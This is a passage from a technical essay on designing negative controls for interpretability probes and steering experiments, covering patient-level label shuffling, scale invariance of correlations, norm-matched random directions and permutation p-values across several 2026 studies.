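When a label belongs to a person, the researcher should shuffle it among people. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* includes a dataset of brain recordings cut into short segments, 11,267 of them for the comparison between Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia. All segments from one patient have the same diagnosis. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses among patients, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.106, so the real score of 0.670 was unremarkable. If they had shuffled the segment labels independently and scored each segment, the standard deviation would have been only about 0.005, and the same score would have been more than 30 standard deviations above chance.

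The split between training and test sets must also keep each patient's segments together. Otherwise the probe could match a test segment to a patient in the training set and output that patient's diagnosis. This wasn't possible for a Korean dataset in the same study, which contains 1,187 recordings but doesn't identify the patients, so the researchers split it by recording. They also tested the probes on 172 recordings that the dataset's creators had marked as having no patient overlap.

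Recordings in such data are grouped by dataset as well as by patient. For all five networks in the study, a linear probe on the activations could identify perfectly which of two datasets a recording came from. If a researcher combined the datasets and one had a higher rate of dementia, a probe could predict dementia better than chance just by identifying the dataset. Shuffling the diagnoses among patients within each dataset would preserve the different rates, so the control would measure how well a probe could predict from the dataset alone.

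In the chain-of-thought study, the researchers trained a probe on each of 25 tasks and tested it on the other 24, which gave 600 results per model. Probes did better on tasks that required the same type of reasoning as the training task, such as arithmetic or logic. The average AUROC for Llama was 0.71 when the types matched and 0.65 when they didn't, and for Qwen it was 0.67 and 0.62. But the 600 results aren't independent, because one unusual task affects 48 of them. The researchers therefore shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 tasks, keeping the number of tasks of each type the same. None of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a difference.

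### An agent that learns from random rewards

Demircan and colleagues' random-reward control is also a structured random target. Besides Q-values, they looked in Llama 3 70B for the temporal-difference (TD) error, the bracketed term in the Q-value update rule. The error is positive when an outcome is better than the agent expected and negative when it is worse.

In the first of three tasks, Llama played a game in which it chose left or right twice per round. The first choice led to an apple or an orange and earned nothing, and the second earned points. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds. It did significantly better than chance and often found the best strategy, while the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

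The researchers fitted three models to Llama's choices and compared their negative log-likelihoods (lower is better). Q-learning scored 2,729, a myopic version that ignored future rewards scored 2,864, and a model that repeated frequent past choices scored 5,745, which was worse than guessing. A sparse autoencoder feature in block 34 had the highest correlation with the TD error of any feature, at 0.58. When the rewards or the effects of the choices changed partway through a game, this feature jumped along with the TD error.

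To test whether Llama used the TD feature, the researchers replaced the activations in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and set the feature to zero. Llama then earned fewer points, and its choices were less like those of a Q-learning agent. Llama's choices did not become less like Q-learning when the researchers instead zeroed the feature with the lowest correlation. Fixing the TD feature at −10 also weakened the correlations with Q-values and TD errors in later blocks.

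In the second task, Llama read the moves of 50 agents crossing a grid, and the control replaced the true rewards in the prompt with random ones. Llama predicted an agent's moves better with the true rewards, so it wasn't just continuing a pattern of moves. The researchers then selected four features in different blocks, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 to the TD error. Setting these features to zero made Llama's predictions significantly worse, but zeroing the features with the lowest correlations in the same blocks had little effect.

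However, the random rewards don't reproduce how Q-values and TD errors change as an agent learns. When rewards are fixed, an agent's Q-values eventually settle and its TD errors shrink toward zero, but neither happens when each reward is randomly +1 or −1. A feature that only tracked how long the agent had been learning could therefore correlate with the size of the real errors but not with the size of the control's. The Q-values and TD errors of another of the 50 agents would be a stricter control, since that agent would be learning too. This control might be too strict late in training, when agents with the same start and goal may take similar routes, much as the rats' sessions followed similar schedules.

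The third task had no rewards. In each of 20 runs, Llama read 401 names produced by a random walk through a network of 15 points in three clusters. The researchers compared two ways of learning the network's structure. One counts how often each point follows another. The other uses TD errors to learn the successor representation, which estimates how often the walk will visit each point in the future, with later visits counting for less.

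| Quantity | Highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| Transition probabilities | 0.49 |
| TD error for the successor representation | 0.60 |
| Surprise under the transition probabilities | 0.18 |

Zeroing the best TD feature, in block 64, lowered Llama's accuracy at predicting the next name from 24.3% to 18.9%. The highest possible accuracy was 25%, because every point had four equally likely successors.

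Comparing the correlations directly is valid only if all four quantities are equally easy to match by chance. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, each row of a fully learned successor representation sums to about 100, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that starts with low estimates must raise them a long way, whereas each row of transition probabilities sums to 1 from the first transition the agent counts. The successor representation may therefore drift more over a run, and a slowly changing feature would then match it better by chance. Pairing Llama's activations from one run with the quantities learned in another would give each quantity its own null distribution. Because the names and the walk differ between runs, any remaining correlation would come from trends over time that the runs share.

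## When matching the scale matters

The successor representation in Demircan and colleagues' third task has much larger values than the transition probabilities, but larger values alone can't raise a correlation. Drawing random values at the scale of the real target, as in the energy study, therefore doesn't change a correlation, although it does affect some other scores.

### Correlation and R² ignore the target's scale

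Suppose a researcher replaces every target value qᵢ with s + cqᵢ, where c is positive. The mean shifts and stretches in the same way, so each value's distance from the mean becomes c(qᵢ − q̄), and

r′ = c · Σ(aᵢ − ā)(qᵢ − q̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · c² · Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²] = r

The shift s drops out and the factor c cancels. A negative c only reverses the sign, which does not change the absolute correlation.

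A uniform random number R between 2 and 13 is just 2 + 11u, where u is uniform between 0 and 1. This rescaling doesn't change the Pearson correlation, so Song and colleagues could have drawn R between 0 and 1 and gotten the same null distribution. They rely on the same property elsewhere in their study, where they compute velocity as the difference between successive positions without dividing by the time step, and point out that this doesn't change the correlation.

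R² from a linear probe also stays the same when the target q is replaced by s + cq, as long as the probe has a constant term. If weights w and constant b give the best least-squares fit to q, then weights cw and constant s + cb give the best fit to s + cq, because every error is c times as large. The squared errors and the target's squared deviations are both multiplied by c², so their ratio and R² don't change, even on held-out data.

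Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights and minimizes

Σ(qᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Multiplying both the target and the weights w by c makes the squared error and the penalty c² times as large. For any λ, the best weights for the new target are therefore the original best weights multiplied by c. If the researcher chooses λ by cross-validation, the chosen value also stays the same.

### Where scale does count

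Other analyses do depend on the target's scale, for different reasons:

- An error in the target's own units grows with the target's spread. Liétard and colleagues' control probes missed by 7,825 km when they permuted the coordinates of real cities. With random latitudes and longitudes between 0 and 1 degree, the control probes would miss by only tens of kilometers, and the real probe's error of 2,612 km would look terrible.
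- Lasso regression penalizes the absolute size of the weights. If the target becomes c times as large, the squared errors grow by c² but the penalty grows only by c, so a fixed penalty becomes weaker.
- A probe without a constant term has to produce the target's mean from the activations. If the activations average zero and carry no information, it will predict zero. For energies with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4, this gives an R² of −49/16, or about −3. For random values centered on zero, it gives 0.
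- A nonlinear probe trained with fixed settings may not reach a large target in time. Under Adam, a common training method, a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step. After 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.001, it has moved by about 1 at most, which is too little if the targets are in the thousands.
- A fixed threshold divides targets with different scales differently. If "high energy" means above 8, random values between 0 and 1 contain no high-energy examples at all.
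- Random numbers in the prompt change what the model reads. Replacing 0.531 with 5,310 changes the digits and may change the number of tokens, so the activations could differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the quantity under study.

Lasso can make a control look far too clean. With one coordinate, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and the usual form of the objective,

(1/2n) · Σ(qᵢ − waᵢ − b)² + λ|w|

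the weight is zero unless |r|σ is greater than λ, where σ is the target's standard deviation. If λ is 1 and σ is 4, the probe ignores correlations below 0.25. A random target with σ = 1 would always get a weight of zero, however well it happened to match the coordinate, while one with σ = 40 would get a nonzero weight for any correlation above 0.025.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by standardizing every target, real or random, before training (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation). Standardizing the targets doesn't help with numbers in the prompt. Demircan and colleagues kept the change to the prompt small by using random rewards with the same two values, +1 and −1, as the real ones.

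### The shape of the distribution is a separate matter

Two targets can have the same mean and spread but differently shaped distributions, and no shift or stretch will turn one into the other. The difference in shape can affect the null distribution when both the activations and the target have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

Take a sparse autoencoder unit that is active in just one of 640 independent readings. Its correlation with any target is

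r = z / √(n − 1)

where z is how many standard deviations the target is from its mean at that reading. A uniform target never gets further than 1.73 standard deviations from its mean, so r can't exceed 0.07. The largest of 640 normal draws is usually about 3 standard deviations out, which allows about 0.12. But if the real target has one value 15 standard deviations above its mean, a unit active only at that reading will have a correlation of 0.59. Among 5,120 such units, each active at a random reading, about eight would coincide with it by luck.

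Those eight units would seem to encode the quantity when compared with uniform or normal random values, but not when compared with shuffled real ones. Energy is likely to cause this problem because it depends on squared velocities and stretches, and squaring exaggerates large values. Heavy tails in the activations alone are less of a concern, because if the target values are independent and normally distributed, the null distribution of r is the same for any activations that vary at all.

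Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied unusually large activations that occur in language models in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the models they examined, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction. A coordinate like this is nearly binary, with large values at only a handful of tokens, so its correlation with a target depends almost entirely on the target's values at those tokens.

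If these tokens come first in each text, any target that is unusual at the start will seem to match the coordinate. Random values drawn independently for each token won't be unusual there, so they will correlate less. Dropping the first token from the analysis may not solve the problem. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen-2.5-7B was still 99.7%.

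### Testing whether a feature tracks the size of numbers

Song and colleagues argue that their control rules out a chance correlation "by capturing numbers with similar scale". The control does help to rule out chance, but it can't test whether the model is responding to numbers of a certain size. The prompt contains positions, which lie between 0.887 and 1.000 in the paper's sample. The researchers drew R themselves and never showed it to the model, so the activations would have been the same whatever R was. Multiplying R by a thousand wouldn't have changed its correlations with the activations.

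A coordinate might also correlate with energy because it tracks the size of the numbers in the prompt, which happens to be related to energy. The study's correlations with the third mass's position and its square are more relevant to this possibility than R is. They stayed roughly level across the model's blocks, whereas the correlations with kinetic and potential energy peaked in the middle. This difference is indirect evidence that the coordinates that match energy in the middle blocks aren't simply tracking the size of the latest number.

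A more direct test would vary the numbers in the prompt while keeping the physics fixed:

1. Write each trajectory in several versions, multiplying all its positions by a random factor after the usual rescaling. This is like changing the unit of length.
2. Choose factors that keep the number of digits the same, and draw them independently of the energy.
3. Correlate each coordinate with the original system's energy and with the factor.

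A coordinate should correlate only with energy if it tracks energy, and only with the scale factor if it tracks the size of the numbers. If energy and the scale factor each accounted for half of the coordinate's variance, both correlations would be about 0.71.

The opposite design keeps a number's size the same and changes how it is written. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for neurons that respond most strongly to numbers around a preferred size, and compared their responses to "17" and "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two sets of responses correlated at 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons, so using zero as the baseline would have exaggerated the result. The researchers conclude that these neurons respond partly to magnitude and not just to particular tokens.

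Changing a number in a prompt can also change the concept being probed. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified directions for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that the researchers tested these directions on prompts that differed only in a number, such as the dose of Tylenol a user claimed to have taken. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, activation of the "afraid" direction increased and activation of the "calm" direction decreased.

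The other words stayed the same, so they can't explain the change. But the Tylenol prompts alone can't rule out a direction that responds to large numbers, which would also have become more active. A prompt in which a larger number is safer would separate the two explanations, because activation along the fear direction should then fall as the number rises.

### Scale inside the network

Rescaling the target doesn't change how well a ridge regression probe fits, but rescaling the activations does. If an untrained copy of a network has activations a tenth as large, a probe needs weights ten times as large to make the same predictions, which makes the penalty 100 times as large. A researcher who uses the same penalty strength λ for both networks might conclude that training added information when it only made the activations bigger. Standardizing the activations or choosing λ separately for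 each network avoids this.

With unpenalized probes, the overall scale of a layer's weights usually matters much less than how the layer treats different directions. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear probe could reconstruct the input to a layer of an image network from the layer's output. They then compared trained layers with random ones. To find out what accounted for the differences, they split each layer's weight matrix into three parts:

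W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V and U are the singular vectors, which give the layer's main input and output directions. The numbers in Σ are the singular values, which measure how much the layer stretches each direction. The singular values together form the layer's spectrum.

Giving random layers the spectrum of trained ones lowered average R² in all 13 networks, by between 0.001 and 0.039. In three of these networks, the researchers then rescaled the layers to the overall size of ordinary random layers, keeping the relative sizes of the singular values. This changed R² by no more than about 0.001, so the effect came from the shape of the spectrum and not from its scale.

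We would expect this because most of these layers set negative outputs to zero and leave positive ones alone, so doubling all their inputs doubles their outputs, and the probe can halve its weights to compensate. Only a fixed constant inside the layer can make this compensation inexact. Of the nine networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection, these three were also the only ones without batch normalization, which automatically rescales a layer's outputs.

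Matching one property at a time can reveal effects that don't show up with a plain random control. In ResNet50, trained and random layers differed by only 0.003 in average R². Giving the random layers the trained singular vectors raised average R² by 0.035, giving them the trained spectrum lowered it by 0.021, and making their outputs zero as often as those of the trained layers lowered it by 0.022. These changes nearly cancel, although they needn't add up exactly when a layer has several trained properties at once.

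### Matching the average number of active features

A control can also match a property's average but not its distribution. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find equivalent items in different formal systems, such as the same theorem in the proof languages Lean 4 and Metamath. They averaged each item's features, giving more weight to rare ones, and looked for the closest match.

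To test whether this required learned features, they replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a random one that also had 131,072 features. The trained encoder had a separate activation threshold for each feature, but they used a single threshold for all the random features, chosen to match the average number active per token. The averages were close, at 122.6 for the random encoder and 127.8 for the trained one. But the random encoder's median was only 50, so a minority of tokens with very many active features must have raised its average. Also, 11% of its features were never active in the sample used to set the threshold.

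The mismatch could matter because the method depends on which features are rare. A feature that never fires contributes nothing, and a token with few active features gives the method less to compare. A closer control would set each random feature's threshold so that the feature fires as often as a trained one, although the number of active features per token could still differ.

The results are probably too far apart for this to be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues scored each search by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct item's place in the list of matches. In searches from Lean 4 to Metamath, the trained encoder scored 0.661 and the random one 0.146. The trained encoder was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons. But without the extra weight for rare features, the random encoder scored slightly higher on the Metamath task, at 0.156 against 0.095, so the advantage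 came from the learned features and the weighting together.

### Matching the size of a push

Researchers often test a direction by steering, which means adding a vector in that direction to the activations while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. A long enough vector will disturb a model whatever its direction, so a random vector is a fair comparison only if it has the same length, or norm, as the steering vector.

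Length also matters when researchers compare models. Wu and colleagues steered Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris. The usual method adds the concept's vector multiplied by a fixed number. The vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual stream's, with no clear relation to model size. They therefore used

h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂

where d̂ is the concept's direction scaled to length 1, so that the push is always the same fraction c of the activation's length.

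With the usual method, larger models seemed easier to steer. With the new method, and with layers and strengths chosen on separate concepts, the trend was no longer significant, though the estimated effect still rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The older scaling at a fixed layer also gave a nonsignificant trend, of 0.22, on the researchers' preferred measure of success. These results are good evidence against inferring a trend from the usual method, but weaker evidence that the mismatched lengths caused the apparent trend.

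A few massive activations can undermine even this correction. If 99.9% of an activation's squared length lies along one direction, the length of the remainder is √0.001, or about 3%, of the total. A push of 10% of the total length would then be about three times as long as that remainder.

When researchers combine several directions, the norm depends on the angles between them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, subtracted three features related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder from the activations of a small Qwen3 model. The sum of three vectors of length 1 with cosines of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110 between them has a length of

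√[3 + 2(−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)] = 1.91

Subtracting 500 times this sum is therefore a push of about 956, comparable to subtracting 1,000 times a single feature. After this push, the model sometimes wrote recipes with the usual layout but meaningless codes in place of the content.

The researchers compared the three features with other triples from the same autoencoder, chosen to have nearly the same combined length and similarly small cosines. They also tried random directions that changed the length and angle of the activations by about the same amount.

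| Directions subtracted | Multiplier | Outputs with placeholder codes |
|---|---|---|
| The three features | 500 | 7 of 72 |
| Five unrelated triples | 500 | 0 of 360 |
| Philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |

The size of the push can't explain the codes, since pushes of similar size in random directions rarely produced them. Four of the seven outputs with codes came from one prompt, a request for a tomato soup recipe, so the 72 outputs are less informative than outputs from 72 different prompts would be. On that prompt, the codes appeared in 4 of 12 outputs for the three features and 2 of 400 for the random directions.

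However, between 8.3% and 54.2% of the outputs for the unrelated control triples broke down in other ways, such as repeating a word many times, compared with 4.2% for the original three. A researcher who counted only those breakdowns would have concluded that the unrelated triples mattered more.

Random directions can also shift a result one way. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction reduced the share of outputs in a category called SOCIAL by 7.81 percentage points at the highest steering strength, compared with no steering. Relative to that random direction, adding the direction found by a probe raised the share by 33.88 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.88. The probe's effect is much larger, but the study used only one random direction, so we can't tell how much the effect varies between random directions.

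A control may need to match how researchers made a direction as well as its length. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which studies how a trait passes down a line of language models, tested an owl-versus-dolphin direction. Its controls included a random vector of the same length and a decoy, the difference between two dolphin directions made from different prompts. The decoy is also a difference between two concept directions but should contain nothing about owls. Adding it produced owl-related output at a rate of at most 0.013, the same as its baseline.

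If the size of a push varies from token to token, a random control needs to match it at each token, not just overall. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives its random direction the same magnitude as the real push at every position.

The choice of perturbation length can even reverse a comparison. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) pushed activations in the direction of sparse autoencoders' reconstruction errors. Among autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output, the errors of those with fewer active features disturbed the output more at lengths above 70 but less at short lengths. The disturbance from these autoencoders' errors also stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose sharply, unlike that from the study's random baseline. A comparison at one matched length could therefore miss a difference that appears at another.

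## How large a correlation chance can produce

The scale of the random values doesn't affect a correlation. The size of the best chance correlation depends mainly on how many features the researcher searches and how many independent values the target takes. In the energy study, unrelated features could produce a best correlation of about 0.15 or about 0.74, depending on how we count the independent values.

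### The best of many unrelated features

Suppose a feature and a target are unrelated, the n pairs of values are independent, and the target is normally distributed. Then the quantity

t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

follows Student's t-distribution, a bell curve whose tails are heavier when n is small. Solving for r gives

r = t/√(n − 2 + t²)

To find the chance level of the best of m features, we look up the value of t that a single unrelated feature exceeds, in either direction, with probability 1/m and convert it to r.

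Song and colleagues don't report a chance level, but their design contains everything needed for a new calculation. They searched 5,120 coordinates per block, so the probability is 1/5,120, or about 0.02%. If their 640 readings count as independent pairs, t is 3.75 and

r = 3.75/√(638 + 3.75²) = 0.15

If the target takes only 20 independent values, one per trajectory, t is 4.66 and

r = 4.66/√(18 + 4.66²) = 0.74

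The table adds the range that contains the best absolute correlation in 90% of random draws. It also includes a search over 500 features, because the coordinates of a residual stream are often correlated with each other and so behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

| Independent features | Independent target values | Level one feature exceeds on average | Best correlation in 90% of draws |
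|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 640 | 0.12 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| 5,120 | 640 | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.59 to 0.76 |
| 5,120 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.82 |

The number of features has little effect on the chance level. The tails of a bell curve fall off so quickly that searching ten times as many features raises t only from about 3.1 to 3.75 when n is large. Even searching all 40 blocks of the model, with 204,800 coordinates, would raise the chance level only to about 0.18 with 640 independent values or 0.83 with 20. Those figures are probably too high, since neighboring blocks share much of their information. But reducing the number of independent values from 640 to 20 makes the chance level about five times as high.

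Looking at more than one feature doesn't solve the problem, because a group of strong correlations could also turn up by chance. Song and colleagues plot the 30 highest correlations in each block. With 20 independent values, we would expect about 30 of 5,120 unrelated coordinates to have correlations above 0.59.

### Why energy may have only 20 independent values

Total energy is conserved, so all 32 readings from a trajectory are paired with the same value. If a coordinate also stays nearly constant within each trajectory, the effective sample size is only about 20.

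Most coordinates will vary within a trajectory, which lowers the chance level. We can write each reading as the coordinate's average for that trajectory plus a deviation from it. The deviations add up to zero within each trajectory while the energy stays fixed, so they contribute nothing to the covariance with energy. They do add to the coordinate's variance, which is in the denominator of the correlation. Therefore

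r = r_between × √s

where r_between is the correlation between the 20 trajectory averages and the 20 energies, and s is the share of the coordinate's variance that lies between trajectories.

If half of every coordinate's variance lies between trajectories, the chance level falls from 0.74 to 0.74 × √0.5, or 0.52. If the share is a tenth, the chance level is 0.23. The share usually won't be much below 1/32, because even averages of 32 independent readings differ slightly by chance. A share of 1/32 would give 0.13, close to the 0.15 for 640 independent pairs. The second figure is slightly higher because the share varies between coordinates, and the best match tends to have a larger share than average.

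The same factor limits real correlations. If half of a coordinate's variance is inside trajectories, its correlation with energy can't exceed 0.71, even if its trajectory averages follow energy perfectly. Song and colleagues correctly mention that energy's constancy lowers its Pearson correlation. But constancy also gives energy fewer independent values than a random target that changes at every step. The chance level for such a random target would be about 0.15 however steady the coordinates were. Energy's correlation could easily exceed that level by chance if enough of the coordinates' variance lay between trajectories.

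This could also affect comparisons between blocks. In the lowest blocks, activations at a delimiter may mostly reflect the delimiter and the nearby digits, which change from step to step. Later blocks can combine information from the whole record, so their activations may be steadier within a trajectory. Chance correlations with energy would then rise toward the middle of the model, as the reported correlations do, while correlations with a constantly changing random target would stay flat. A longer history could have a similar effect by giving the model more information about the whole trajectory. Whether this happens in Qwen3 is unknown, but researchers could find out by calculating s for every coordinate from the activations already recorded.

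### What the calculation leaves open

Song and colleagues don't say how often R changed. If they drew one value per trajectory, R had the same disadvantage as energy, and the calculation above is no reason to doubt the comparison.

In the current version of the study, the strongest correlations are with the Lagrangian, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy. It changes throughout a trajectory as energy passes between the two forms, so it takes more than 20 independent values, but probably far fewer than 640 because consecutive values are similar. It also varies more in high-energy trajectories, so a few of the 20 trajectories may account for most of the variance. The same applies to kinetic and potential energy, and the chance level for all three quantities probably lies between the levels for 20 and 640 independent values.

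Some of the other results are hard to explain by chance alone. The correlations were lower when the model's forecasts failed than when they were valid, and much lower for a system of four masses than for systems of two or three. These comparisons use the same number of coordinates, and if they also use the same number of trajectories, the chance level should be similar, unless the activations were less steady in some conditions than in others.

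The trend with model size is weaker evidence. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the highest correlation with the Lagrangian increased with size. The smallest model has 1,024 coordinates per block, and the largest has five times as many. With 20 independent values, the extra coordinates alone would raise the chance level from 0.68 to 0.74. The increase is small, but a researcher should subtract it before attributing the trend to better representations.

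In the first version of the study, Song and colleagues also checked against chance by comparing correlations across the 1% of autoencoder units that correlated best with total energy. In the mass-spring system, units with higher correlations with total energy also tended to have higher correlations with kinetic and potential energy. The relationship between their correlations with total energy and with the random target was much weaker. The researchers took this as a sign that the units captured energy itself and did not just happen to match its values.

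However, total energy is the sum of kinetic and potential energy, and trajectories with more total energy usually have more of both. A unit that correlates with total energy by chance will therefore tend to correlate with both parts too, but not with the random target, which is unrelated to energy. So a chance correlation could pass this check just as a real one would.

A random target with one value per trajectory would settle the matter for total energy:

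1. Shuffle the 20 real energies among the trajectories, and give each trajectory its new energy at all 32 steps.
2. Correlate every coordinate with the shuffled energies, and record the highest absolute correlation.
3. Repeat this with, say, 999 different shuffles.
4. Compare the highest correlation with the real energies to the 999 highest ones from the shuffles.

For quantities that change over time, such as the Lagrangian, the researcher would move each trajectory's whole 32-step series to another trajectory.

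Simulating more trajectories would also lower the chance level. With one energy per trajectory and perfectly steady coordinates, it falls from 0.74 with 20 trajectories to 0.36 with 100 and 0.12 with 1,000. Recording more steps from the same 20 trajectories wouldn't lower it.

### Comparing the best with the best

The procedure above uses a maximum statistic, which is the highest score in the whole search. For null draw number k, it is

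M_k = the largest |r| between any feature and the k-th random target

The researcher compares the real maximum with the range of these null maxima. Thomas Nichols and Andrew Holmes explained the method in a 2002 primer on permutation tests for brain imaging, where researchers routinely test many thousands of locations at once.

The null maxima can also provide a threshold for individual features. If only 5% of the maxima exceed 0.82, a researcher who reports every feature with a correlation above 0.82 has about a 5% chance of reporting any false positives when no feature is related to the target.

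A single threshold for all features can be too high for those whose chance correlations vary little. With 20 trajectories, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.23 for a coordinate that is constant within each trajectory, and about 0.04 for one whose readings are all independent. A correlation of 0.4 is therefore unremarkable for the first coordinate but about ten standard deviations from zero for the second. Even so, it falls below a single threshold of 0.82, which is set mostly by the steady coordinates. The researcher can avoid this by dividing each feature's correlation by the standard deviation of that feature's own null correlations before taking the maximum.

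Choosing the best layer can also raise the score that chance produces. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the 2026 study of medical question answering, reports an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers with shuffled labels. The best layers scored between 0.497 and 0.622 across four models and four writing styles, averaging 0.557.

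We can estimate how much of this to expect from the search. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, and the test set has n₁ independent examples of one class and n₂ of the other, the AUROC has a standard deviation of

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂)]

The study's main test set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, so AUROC scores produced by chance have a standard deviation of 0.041. The researchers tested every second layer, or about 15 per model. If those layers were independent, the best one would have an average AUROC of about 0.57 by chance, slightly above the study's 0.557. The 16 combinations of model and style give about 240 scores in all, and we would expect one of them to exceed 0.61. A search of this size should therefore produce a top score close to the study's 0.622 by chance, if the shuffled-label probes had the same test set.

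This estimate is rough because the correct and incorrect answers are paired by question. Shuffling the training labels also makes the layers' results depend on each other. A shuffled set may happen to match the real labels on slightly more than half of the examples, which pushes the probes in every layer slightly toward the right answers. Another shuffle might push them all the other way. Repeating the shuffle and recording the best layer's result each time would account for this variation.

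The study's main finding holds under the stricter comparison. On textbook-style questions, the best layers with real labels scored between 0.733 and 0.802, while the best layers with shuffled labels scored between 0.509 and 0.562.

### How many random draws are enough

The p-value formula, (b + 1)/(B + 1) for B null draws of which b match or beat the real score, counts the real target as one of the possible assignments. If the null hypothesis is true and the shuffles respect the structure of the data, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it comes first with probability 1/(B + 1). Dividing b by B instead would give a p-value of zero whenever no draw matched or beat the real score, even though chance could produce such a score. Belinda Phipson and Gordon Smyth objected to this practice in their 2010 paper *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*.

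With 20 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, so the real score has to beat every draw for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Suppose a random target would match or beat the real score 2% of the time. The probability that at least one of 20 draws does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third, so the researcher will often miss a result that more draws would have supported.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* shows the limits of what 100 draws can establish. It tests EEG networks including BIOT and REVE. For the seizure task, the researchers shuffled labels within each patient, because every patient had segments with and without a seizure. For the other tasks, they shuffled diagnoses among patients.

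| Task and network | Real AUROC | Shuffled mean and standard deviation | Distance in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not, REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 29 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 4.6 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 2.1 | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 1.4 | 0.0990 |

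The first two results have the same p-value, 1/101, because no shuffle exceeded either of them and 100 shuffles cannot give a lower value. The seizure result is much further from the shuffled mean than the other result is. Researchers should report this distance along with the p-value, but converting it to a very small probability would require assuming that the null distribution is normal far into its tails.

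The third p-value rests on a single shuffle, out of 100, that did as well as the real diagnoses. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such shuffles runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, so another hundred shuffles could move the result to the other side of 0.05. Running more shuffles would easily remove this uncertainty, without needing more patients.

The number of patients also determines how widely the chance scores vary. For 36 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 29 healthy people, the AUROC formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.073. The table shows the same value for BIOT, even though the researchers scored that probe on 13,170 segments.

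Correcting for multiple tests raises the number of draws needed. This study reports six permutation tests, so the corrected cutoff is 0.05 divided by six, or about 0.0083. No result based on 100 shuffles can reach that cutoff, but 119 shuffles would be just enough. In a search over 5,120 features, the same correction would require 102,399 draws before any feature could pass. A maximum statistic needs only 19 draws to reach 0.05, because it makes one comparison for the whole search. A few hundred or a thousand would still be better, for the reasons above.

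### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on another

Researchers can also choose the best feature on one dataset and test it on another. The test involves no search, so they can compare the feature's new score with the chance level for a single feature. The new score is also a fairer estimate of how strong the relation is, because the best score in a search is usually partly luck.

*Learning to Read Out* uses this approach to find which features of a language model's output layer matter for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researchers split 320 examples in half at random. They used one half to select the eight features that contributed most to the choice, then removed those features and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell from 90% to 48.7%, about the level of guessing. When they instead removed random features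 with similar properties, accuracy was 93.1%.

The second half gives a fair test of those eight features for examples like these. But a random split can put the same nouns in both halves, so the features might matter less for new nouns. Splitting the data so that no noun appears in both halves would test that.

Choosing a result after seeing the scores does no harm when the choice works against the researchers' argument. In the same study, the researchers argued that output layers could not yet express what activations from an early stage of training contained. They decoded those activations with output layers from many other stages and reported the most accurate one, calling it an upper bound because they picked it after seeing the scores. In Pythia-6.9B, even the best output layer was at chance after 512 training steps, while a linear probe on the same activations was almost perfect. Picking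 the best output layer could only have narrowed this gap, so the search can't explain it.

The rule for choosing a layer can matter a lot when a study compares conditions. In the medical study, the researchers chose the best layer for each writing style using the same examples on which they reported the score. They also tried other rules, and the average drop from textbook style to the other styles ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 depending on the rule. When they tested the probes on questions from another medical exam, they kept the layer they had chosen on the original questions, so the new scores did not benefit from choosing the layer on the examples being scored.

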